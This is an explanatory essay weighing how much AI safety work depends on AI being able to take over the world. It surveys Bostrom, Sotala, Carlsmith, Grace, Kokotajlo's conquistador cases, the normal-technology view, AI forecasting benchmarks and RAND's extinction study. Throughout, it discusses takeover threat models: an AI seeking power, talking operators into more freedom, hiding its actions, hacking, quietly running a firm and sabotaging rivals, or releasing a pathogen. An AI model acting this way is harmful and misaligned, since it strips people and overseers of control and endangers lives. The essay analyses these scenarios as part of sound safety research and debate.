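# Does the value of AI safety work depend on superintelligence being able to take over the world?

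## The question and its terms

AI safety work is research and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, as well as tests for dangerous abilities, security against theft and tampering, and governance by companies and states. Much of the case for this work depends on the takeover premise, the claim that advanced AI could gain decisive power over society. Many people doubt this claim. The question is how much of the value of safety work would remain if they are right.

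Three answers dominate the debate. The oldest is that safety work matters chiefly because superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, could take over the world. A takeover here means that AI systems gain control over society that humans cannot reverse. The second is that AI could take over without being superintelligent, through large numbers of systems or a few dangerous skills, so the work would matter even if superintelligence never came. The third is that the work matters even if AI could never take over, because AI might still help a small group kill millions, keep a dictatorship in power, or become so entangled in the economy that correcting its mistakes would do too much damage.

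The balance among these answers has shifted over time. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski described an early argument that an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) was likely, through a failure of alignment and a sudden jump in AI capability. Later writers dropped the sudden jump, and others turned to misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski thought that the newer arguments were less detailed and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

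The AI researcher Richard Ngo counted at least six separate arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), and noted that a person could believe any one of them without the rest. Ngo saw some cause for concern in this, because if a field's conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it change, its members may be reasoning backwards from what they already want to believe. But he pointed out that people worrying about nuclear weapons in the 1930s could have given several unrelated reasons, such as deliberate use, accidents and political instability, and their concern would still have been sound. The number of arguments therefore settles little, and it is more useful to ask what each one requires an AI to be able to do.

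### Bostrom's definitions and argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing even better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a full argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, quoted in Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), covers any mind that “greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans” across nearly every field people care about. A mind could meet this definition without having money, weapons, legal authority or access to machinery.

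A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology and other areas that matter, large enough for "complete world domination", a phrase of Bostrom's that *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) adopts. Either humans or an AI could hold it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes one school of thought in which the first state or company to build superintelligence keeps control of it and dominates its rivals, and another in which the builders lose control and the AI itself becomes dominant. The size of the lead also depends on the holder's rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

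How a lead could grow that large depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that systems built like today's language models would need months to years, which would give rivals time to take off too. Both cases rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Bostrom models the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system (*O*) divided by the system's resistance to being improved (*R*), or *dI/dt = O/R*, where *I* is intelligence. If the AI supplies more effort as it gets smarter, and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall replies that resistance may rise too, because the easy discoveries come first. If it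 rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear. Benthall concedes that this is not a refutation, and because nobody has a unit for either quantity, the equation is more useful for identifying where the two disagree than for settling who is right.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. No public model is yet far better than the best people at virtually everything, so Bostrom's argument is still about future systems.

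Bostrom's book does not set that argument out as a list. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs it, and carries it through to the value of safety work, in seven premises:

1. Someone is likely to develop superintelligence within decades or centuries.
2. Some superintelligent agent would then be likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased. *(This is the premise about power.)*
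3. That agent would probably capture most of the resources within reach, in space as well as on Earth, for its own purposes.
4. Those purposes would probably clash with human values.
5. Safety work has a non-trivial chance of making this outcome noticeably less likely.
6. If so, the expected value of safety work is exceptionally high.
7. People trying to do the most good should put a large share of their money and talent where expected value is highest.

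The last two premises come mostly from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good. Bostrom's book barely discusses them.

Other readers also isolate the power premise, but they word it differently. Gregor Betz's argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's “Superintelligence”* (2017), labels it “Superpower” and includes both physical and cognitive means of bringing the Earth's resources, including humans, under control. Benthall splits the premise into the claim that enough intelligence, relative to everyone else's, brings a decisive advantage and the claim that an intelligence explosion would put one system that far ahead. Either claim could be false while the other is true. A machine might be far more intelligent than any rival and still find no way to gain control. Or intelligence might be as powerful as Bostrom thinks, but ten comparable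 machines might arrive in the same year and hold one another in check. Even then, humans would not be safe. According to a reader's summary of Adamczewski's essay, a decisive advantage depends on the gap between the leading AI and the next one, whereas human values could lose out because of the gap between AIs in general and people.

Being able to seize power is also different from wanting to. Barrett and Baum assume for their analysis that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage is not a catastrophe unless it uses that advantage to cause one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges a six-step argument by Joe Carlsmith: (1) people will be able to build powerful AI agents; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive; (4) some misaligned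 agents will seek power over humans; (5) the problem will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI without the AI pursuing it to the point of disempowering everyone. This is a serious objection to the fourth and fifth steps, but it does not challenge the power premise, because a machine could be capable of a takeover and have no inclination towards one. Carlsmith's steps never mention superintelligence and require only AI that is powerful enough.

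The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three meanings in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. The power premise needs the first, since hacking, persuasion and weapons research are very different skills. According to the essay, premise 4 is plausible only on the third, because a mind that could also ponder moral dilemmas and write poetry would surely question an absurd goal. One reader replied that some famous intellectuals have been very learned and still had appalling aims, which seems right. Using the first meaning throughout makes the power premise easier to assess, but premise 4 then needs separate evidence about what goals AI systems develop.

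### Four grades of power

Taking over the world would be very hard, and an AI could do terrible harm without being able to do it. Kaj Sotala (2018) made this point in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, arguing against the standard story in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Sotala wrote that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it has whatever abilities a takeover requires, and that an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. The abilities Sotala had in mind were social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which could emerge at any point between narrow AI and full superintelligence, according to the abstract of Sotala's full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*.

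It helps to separate four things that people mean when they call an AI powerful:

- It could dominate the world. This is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.
- It could destroy civilisation without surviving to rule what was left.
- It could hold a large advantage that falls short of domination. Sotala's term is a major strategic advantage, meaning one “sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society”, where a catastrophe involves ten million or more deaths.
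- It could be too costly to switch off, because too much depends on it.

Anything that could destroy civilisation also has a major strategic advantage by Sotala's definition, but the two are worth distinguishing because a society can recover from ten million deaths and may not recover from losing its institutions and most of its people. Switching off an AI system could also do too much damage to be worthwhile, even if the system had no weapons and wasn't hostile. Amadori and colleagues describe how this could happen as organisations hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, both because the systems make them well and because organisations in competitive fields, including the military, fear falling behind if they hold back.

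Sotala argues that rivalry could lead an AI to attempt a takeover even when it is likely to fail. Suppose two AI systems could each dominate the world after long enough preparation. The longer one waits, the greater the chance that the other moves first, so each has a reason to act early, perhaps with slim odds of success. If there were many such systems, several might try and fail, and a failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people and leave governments too disrupted to manage the next AI that got out of hand. An AI might also seek only enough autonomy to protect itself from stronger machines. None of these scenarios requires an AI to achieve domination before it causes harm. The argument assumes AIs that plan strategically and care about outcomes far in the future, so it carries less weight for a reader who doubts this, but accidents and misuse could cause harm without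 such AIs.

### Four test cases

The table applies the four grades to one human institution and three imaginary AIs.

| | Dominate the world | Destroy civilisation | Major strategic advantage | Too costly to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed state | No, while others can retaliate | Perhaps, with the largest arsenals | Yes | Yes, in the sense that nobody can safely disarm it |
| A brilliant system that can only answer questions | Only through people who follow its advice | Only through people who follow its advice | Only through people who follow its advice | Possibly, once people rely on it |
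| A million copies of a skilled worker | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possible, if they act together | Likely, if their work is essential |
| An AI that releases a pathogen and perishes with its victims | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The nuclear-armed state is the only case with a real history. Pimpale thinks the closest precedent for a decisive strategic advantage is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower refused, saying, “There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets.” People disagree about whether such a war would have led to world domination. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, one reader thought repeated strikes on Soviet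 cities could have achieved it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered.

Pimpale would deny that the United States had a decisive advantage for another reason, counting an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it. It seems better to separate ability from willingness, because alignment work affects what an AI is willing to do, while security work affects what it is able to do. In any case, any such advantage ended once the Soviet Union could strike back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of the race to build superintelligence, argues that to give one state a decisive military advantage today, superintelligence would have to undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

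A nuclear power can kill tens of millions of people and still fail to make a rival do what it wants. This capacity to kill doesn't require unusual intelligence. As Sotala remarks, whoever is authorised to control such an arsenal could start a world war with “no superhuman smarts needed”.

The answering machine has the opposite profile. Suppose it outthinks every human expert but has no bank account, network access or hands. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) represents an agent's real-world impact as IKC + KC + C, where intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) are each scored from 0 to 1. Luuk defines control as the set of actions an agent can carry out with its existing permissions, tools and physical access. If the answering machine scores 1 for intelligence and knowledge but only 0.1 for control, its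 total is 0.3. An official with full control but zero for intelligence and knowledge scores 1. The equal weighting of the three terms is a modelling choice, so the exact figures mean little. But because every term is multiplied by C, a system with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is.

Even a machine that only answers questions has some control, because people read its answers. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and no manager wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice the AI runs the company. In Sotala's most extreme version, a company guided this way sabotages its competitors' AI projects and becomes the dominant power in the world. If a very intelligent system can usually increase its own control, by persuading people or breaking into computers, any gap between its intelligence and its power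 will soon close.

With a million copies of a skilled worker, no single copy is superhuman at anything, and their effect depends mainly on who directs them. Grace notes that all the running copies of an AI program could together be worth more than the joint efforts of the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because they may work for thousands of different owners with conflicting aims. New technologies usually end up spread among many owners in this way. A million copies pursuing one plan would be more like a large and unusually disciplined organisation, though Holden Karnofsky's argument that human-level AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone relies on far larger populations acting together. Even copies that never coordinate could become too important to switch off. If they keep hospitals, banks and power companies running, turning them all off at once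 would be a disaster.

The AI that releases a pathogen fails Bostrom's test completely. It depends on power stations and repair crews, so it stops running soon after the pathogen kills the crews, and nobody ends up in control. This would still be among the worst outcomes by any ordinary standard, and it requires only competence in one field and access to the means, rather than general brilliance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom raises a similar possibility that involves no AI agent, in which advances in do-it-yourself biology might let anyone with basic training kill millions. An AI could contribute to such a disaster through its own misjudgement, through a malfunction, or on the orders of a person who wanted it to happen. Much of the work needed to prevent it is the same in each case, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge and controlling who can use them.

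### Strategic value

The strategic value of safety work is how much a unit of that work, such as one researcher's year, improves the expected future compared with the best other use of the same effort. "Expected" means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. Even if AI could do great harm, safety work has little strategic value if nothing anyone does now would change the danger, or if so many people already work on it that one more would add nothing.

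Few events have changed human life more than the industrial revolution, yet it is hard to say what a well-meaning person in 1780 could have done to improve its long-run effects. Ngo credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with drawing the lesson that AI safety work is important only if AI will have a huge impact and people can steer it. Ngo guessed that AI would be easier to steer than the industrial revolution, because it would develop faster and power would be more concentrated during the transition.

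The value of AI safety work also depends on what else the same effort could achieve. The *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes three reasons the effort might do more good elsewhere: some other risk may look more promising to work on, something else momentous may happen before advanced AI arrives, or safety research may be unproductive until there are advanced systems to test it on. The third reason is much weaker now that researchers have capable agents to study. The other two still apply, even for people who accept that AI is dangerous.

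People who argue about the importance of AI safety are often answering two different questions: whether the work is worth doing at all, and whether it deserves priority over everything else a talented person might do. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel supports the continued growth of the field, but wants much better analysis of the arguments before urging people to leave other good work for it. Whether superintelligence could take over the world matters most for the second question, because an irreversible loss of control over the whole future can outweigh nearly any competing cause, even at a low probability. The risk of an AI disaster that kills ten million people is reason enough to fund safety work, but that work would then have to compete with preparing for pandemics and preventing nuclear war.

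## Whether greater intelligence gives power over people

A superintelligence would begin as software on computers that somebody else owns. To gain power over people, it would have to turn better thinking into money, machines, weapons or human cooperation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six skills that could do this and calls them cognitive superpowers. The table's first two columns follow Bostrom, and the third lists what each skill would still need from the outside world.

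| Superpower | How it could become control | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The system improves itself and acquires skills it lacks | Computing power |
| Strategy | It makes long plans and outmanoeuvres intelligent opponents | People or machines to carry out the plans |
| Persuasion | It wins supporters, sways governments, or talks its operators into giving it more freedom | People who listen and stay loyal |
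| Hacking | It takes over computers, money and connected machinery | Targets on a network, and defenders who respond too late |
| Technology | It designs better weapons or surveillance than any rival has | Laboratories, factories, materials and time for testing |
| Earning money | It buys hardware, services and influence | Some way of holding property, openly or through a front |

These skills could strengthen one another. A system could use stolen money to pay for laboratory work, or persuade people to give it access to more computers. AI research stands out because a system with only that skill might use it to acquire the other five.

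The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), was surprised that Bostrom spends less than three pages on how a takeover would work. Bostrom sketches two possibilities, self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology that spreads before people notice, and a virus that kills everyone. He warns readers not to dwell on such details, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. Chess offers some support for this, since people can expect a much stronger player to win without knowing its moves in advance. Lee gives the best chess programs a rating of about 3,500 and the best humans about 2,800, and under the standard rating formula a program with that 700-point lead would take about 98% of the points. But chess players start with equal pieces, and their ratings are based on thousands of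 past games, whereas an AI trying to take over a society would start with hardly any resources, and there are no past attempts from which to estimate its chances.

### The comparison with other species

People who expect greater intelligence to prevail anyway often point to other animals. Understanding AI quotes two famous examples. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, said in 2023 that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's possible position to that of ants that drown when the engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project floods their land, even though the engineer doesn't hate ants.

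The comparison works only if AI passes human level by a wide margin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, thinks it will. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the human brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Within a year, AI went from losing every match against the weakest professionals at the board game Go to winning every match against the strongest.

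All of this concerns ability, but MIRI's definition of superintelligence also covers power. Unlike Bostrom's, it requires AI to surpass humans substantially in every capacity, including economic and military ones. A system that met it would be powerful almost by definition, so a sceptic should ask whether a mind that thinks far better than people would necessarily meet that definition.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that greater intelligence would give power over people. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Grace also does not think that individual intelligence explains human dominance. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Grace attributes most of the difference to knowledge accumulated and shared over many generations, and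 to people's ability to coordinate in large numbers. Unaided human intelligence achieves very little, which Grace describes as “A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes.” Lee similarly argues that a modern person sent back 100,000 years would not dominate the nearest tribe of Neanderthals, even with expert knowledge of guns, because the time traveler would starve or die in a fight long before being able to make one.

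An AI, however, unlike a person in the Stone Age, could read most of what people have written down. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at both absorbing this knowledge and coordinating with one another. If humans dominate other species through their societies rather than as individuals, a large population of AIs is more likely to threaten human society than one brilliant machine. Grace thinks AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if their combined abilities only slightly exceeded those of John von Neumann, a famously clever mathematician, but probably could if together they matched a million human civilisations.

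Grace also argues that cleverness gives people only modest advantages within their own society. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, “isn't a major force in the world”. Even with von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people and several years to build the atomic bomb. Grace cites chess in response to the possible objection that humans are too similar for such comparisons to mean much. The gap between the worst and best human players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving pieces at random.

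This evidence counts more against a takeover by a slightly superhuman AI than by a vastly superhuman one. About one person in fifty has an IQ of 130 or more, and nobody fears a takeover by a machine that is cleverer than 98% of people. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues concede that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. They add that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that no one could make good predictions about either without knowing this. They are right that large gaps matter, but the comparison doesn't show how large a gap an AI would need to overcome people who start out with all the money, weapons and legal authority.

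### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes overcome societies that had nearly all the resources. Kokotajlo, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, examines three cases: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean.

| | Cortés, 1519–1521 | Pizarro, from 1532 | Afonso, 1506–1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own men | About 500 at first, about 1,000 in the final assault | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
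| Target | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Strategic ports, in a region far richer than Portugal |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Some of the Inca generals | Yes, and crucial to success |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, before the final assault | Yes, along with a civil war | None that helped |

Figures for Cortés's initial force vary a little. Kokotajlo gives about 500 men and 13 horses, while Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon.

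Cortés and Pizarro each asked for an audience with the emperor and then took him hostage. Cortés ruled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, through its captive emperor until the city rebelled. By then he had also beaten a Spanish force twice the size of his own, sent to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, and recruited the survivors. He fought his way out of the city with heavy losses and returned the next year with a huge army of local people who resented Aztec rule. At most about one in a hundred of the attackers were Spanish. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and subjugated their allies as well.

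Spanish guns, steel and horses helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that equipment explains the conquest. If Cortés had handed all of it to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century. An AI might gain the same skills through intelligence instead of experience. It would not need miraculous weapons, and it might work through people, like Sotala's corporate adviser, by helping one human faction defeat the others.

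The most common objection is that disease was the main cause of the conquests. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox mattered as much as arms and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlán. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* attributes the victories to a combination of causes, including boldness, firepower, horses and divisions within the two empires. Kokotajlo replied to readers who raised this objection that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that Cortés had made considerable progress before it arrived, and that Afonso succeeded without it. But Afonso had superior ships and support from home, and he wanted to hold ports, which is easier than ruling an empire, so the only case without disease is also the least like a takeover.

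Precedents such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs show that a conqueror can begin with less power than everyone else combined. They are weaker evidence that greater intelligence can make up for the difference, since the Spanish aren't thought to have been more intelligent than the Aztecs. The conquistadors could also ride, fight and meet potential allies in person, whereas an AI would need people or robots to do these things for it.

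### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. They hold the normal technology view, that AI will spread over decades like electricity and stay under human control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so an AI's rivals would be people with AI of their own. They see no useful sense in which an AI would be more intelligent than those people.

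Narayanan and Kapoor split the fear of AI into two causal steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that power will follow, so they concentrate on giving the system acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

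Lee thinks the most important of these outside limits is the physical world. When the physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, he couldn't build one alone, so he wrote to President Roosevelt. The bomb took tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. A superintelligence with an idea for a new weapon would face the same problem, and it would need people to keep its data centres running in the meantime.

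The need for practical knowledge is another obstacle. Modern industry relies on thousands of specialised jobs, each with its own equipment and skills. Narayanan and Kapoor note that organisations never write down much of what they know, so an AI cannot learn it by reading. Grace points out that a factory contains its builders' ideas, which even its owner may not have in explicit form. An AI could learn such things by working in industry, but only if people let it.

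According to Grace, people mostly get power by selling their labour and buying a share of what society produces. An AI's owner, however, would normally receive the income from its labour. If AI systems also cannot vote, hold property or sign contracts, and people distrust them, they could do most of the world's thinking and still gain very little power.

These limits are real, but people maintain nearly all of them and can change their minds. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by a hospital. The group thinks restricting a system's access is a poor substitute for giving it good goals once it is very capable. The CIA, for comparison, has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its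 employees are Russian spies.

An AI could also depend on people without being under their control, as kings depended on farmers. Lee doubts that an AI could find co-conspirators willing to work in secret for months or years, because it would have no friends and could never meet anyone in person. But an organisation can get a great deal of help from people who do not know its purpose. Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know they were building a bomb, although that project had a government's backing, which a rogue AI would have to acquire. Lee's claim that an AI would have no friends looks weaker now, since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the popularity of AI companions had taken most observers by surprise.

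Lee's reassurance about hacking also deserves caution. An expert Lee consulted named three attacks on physical facilities as the most important in the 15 years to 2023: a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme, an attack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and one that closed an American fuel pipeline for several days. Lee thinks that even if AI made such attacks a hundred times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than a threat to humanity's existence. That may be true of separate attacks by criminals, but a coordinated campaign by one attacker would be harder to recover from, since repair crews can restore a single power grid in hours partly because everything around it still works. Lee also accepts that a takeover would become more plausible once robots do a large share of physical work.

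### Forecasting as a test

Some of the disagreement is about how much better than people an AI could be. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an AI has no headroom there. Grace thinks there is probably a lot of headroom in most important tasks, but considers it an open question.

Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. An initial error *e* becomes *e*·exp(*λt*) after time *t*, where *λ* is the rate of growth. If a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches *a*, it lasts for *T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*a*/*e*). Because of the logarithm, even large gains in accuracy extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every day, measuring the present a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by about ten days,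 and measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by about twenty. If human affairs behave like this, a superintelligence's elaborate plans would soon go wrong too, and Grace imagines a world in which only slightly more complicated schemes than today's are feasible.

Chaos limits prediction, but a strategist can also react to events. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, and improvised. A strategist also only has to be somewhat better than the opponent, even if both predict the future badly. Chaos is therefore a good argument that no one could make a perfect plan years in advance, but a weaker argument that people could hold off an opponent who adapts faster than they do.

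Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Grace. They think trained humans are already close to the limit in many areas, because no one can remove the error that remains. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI will not “meaningfully outperform trained humans” at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that their wording is somewhat imprecise, since it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience or badly calibrated probabilities.

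Alexander and colleagues agree that some forecasting error is irreducible, but see no reason why the limit should fall exactly at the level of humans, whom evolution did not select for skill at forecasting. In 1980, they suggest, placing the limit at the human level would have meant placing it at professional pundits. Later it would have meant superforecasters (the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified), and then teams of superforecasters.

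AI forecasters improved very quickly after the prediction. In October 2025, superforecasters, the best human forecasters, were still clearly ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5. Brier scores measure the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

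In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville describes a similar change of mind. A year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks it is close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has some stake in the matter, but the standings in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines, also support his view. On 20 August, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places. They finished in the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

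A separate Metaculus comparison fits the prediction's wording better because it sets the best AI systems against a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. The *p*-value was 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the best ones, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points.

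So the forecasting prediction has held up as written, at least against teams of professionals, whom AI has matched but not meaningfully outperformed. The test is imperfect because Metaculus also asks about matters outside geopolitics, such as Tesla's car deliveries. The theory behind the prediction is less secure, because AI could be level with the professionals either because humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy or because AI is on its way past them. If AI forecasters stay level for several more seasons while the underlying models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence for a limit near human performance. If AI pulls ahead, any limit must be higher than the professionals' level.

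An AI that was only as accurate as human forecasters would still be very useful to whoever controlled it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An equally accurate AI can answer far more questions. Alexander also notes that most forecasting contests test predictions of whether something will happen, and that it is still uncertain how well AI predicts what would happen if some other event came first. A would-be ruler needs the second kind of prediction, because every plan depends on the effects of actions not yet taken.

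Persuasion is harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor object to experiments in which people lose little or nothing by changing their minds. They discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to make small sacrifices, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which is something people do anyway. A fair test of the prediction would compare AI with trained human persuaders and measure whether listeners acted seriously against their own interests. No ethics committee would approve the most important version of that test, in which the listener helps with something dangerous. So even if an AI became much better than people at changing opinions, we still wouldn't know whether it could recruit accomplices. Forecasting offers little guidance, because a forecaster can practise on thousands of questions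 with clear answers, while a persuader would rarely learn which argument convinced someone to betray their employer.

### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked what an AI would have to do to kill everyone, rather than how capable it might become. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all of them sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they counted only the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilisation.

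They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** The team concluded that this would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Disease.** They judged this a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle for an AI would be communities that cut themselves off from everyone else.
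- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. Deliberate production of much stronger greenhouse gases, on an industrial scale and without anyone stopping it, might not.

The hypothesis therefore failed for two of the three routes, although Vermeer stresses that each would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, win human help while concealing what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Intelligence might let it persuade people and hide its actions. But control of physical systems depends much more on what people have connected and automated, as Lee argues, and survival without people depends on robots and power supplies.

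An AI would not have to cause human extinction to take over the world. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would destroy civilisation, but the study would not count it as extinction, because more than 800,000 people would survive and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI that wanted to rule would have no reason to kill everyone, and could keep the people it needed to run its power stations. The conclusion about nuclear weapons is therefore much less reassuring about who would be in charge afterwards than about whether the species would survive.

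## Whether one AI or its owner could get far ahead of everyone else

Rivals with comparable AI could restrain even a superintelligence. To dominate them, an AI or its owner would have to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage.

A company would have to get ahead of other companies and its own government. An AI acting on its own would also have to get past its developer, who might have other copies of the AI that still follow instructions and could help stop it.

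### The size of a lead

Suppose that AI ability, on some measure, doubles every *d* months, and that the leading project is *L* months ahead of the next one. In those *L* months the leader doubles its ability *L*/*d* times, so it is 2^(*L*/*d*) times ahead. The same lead on the calendar is worth far more when progress is fast:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
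|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times ahead | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 10 times | 4,096 times |

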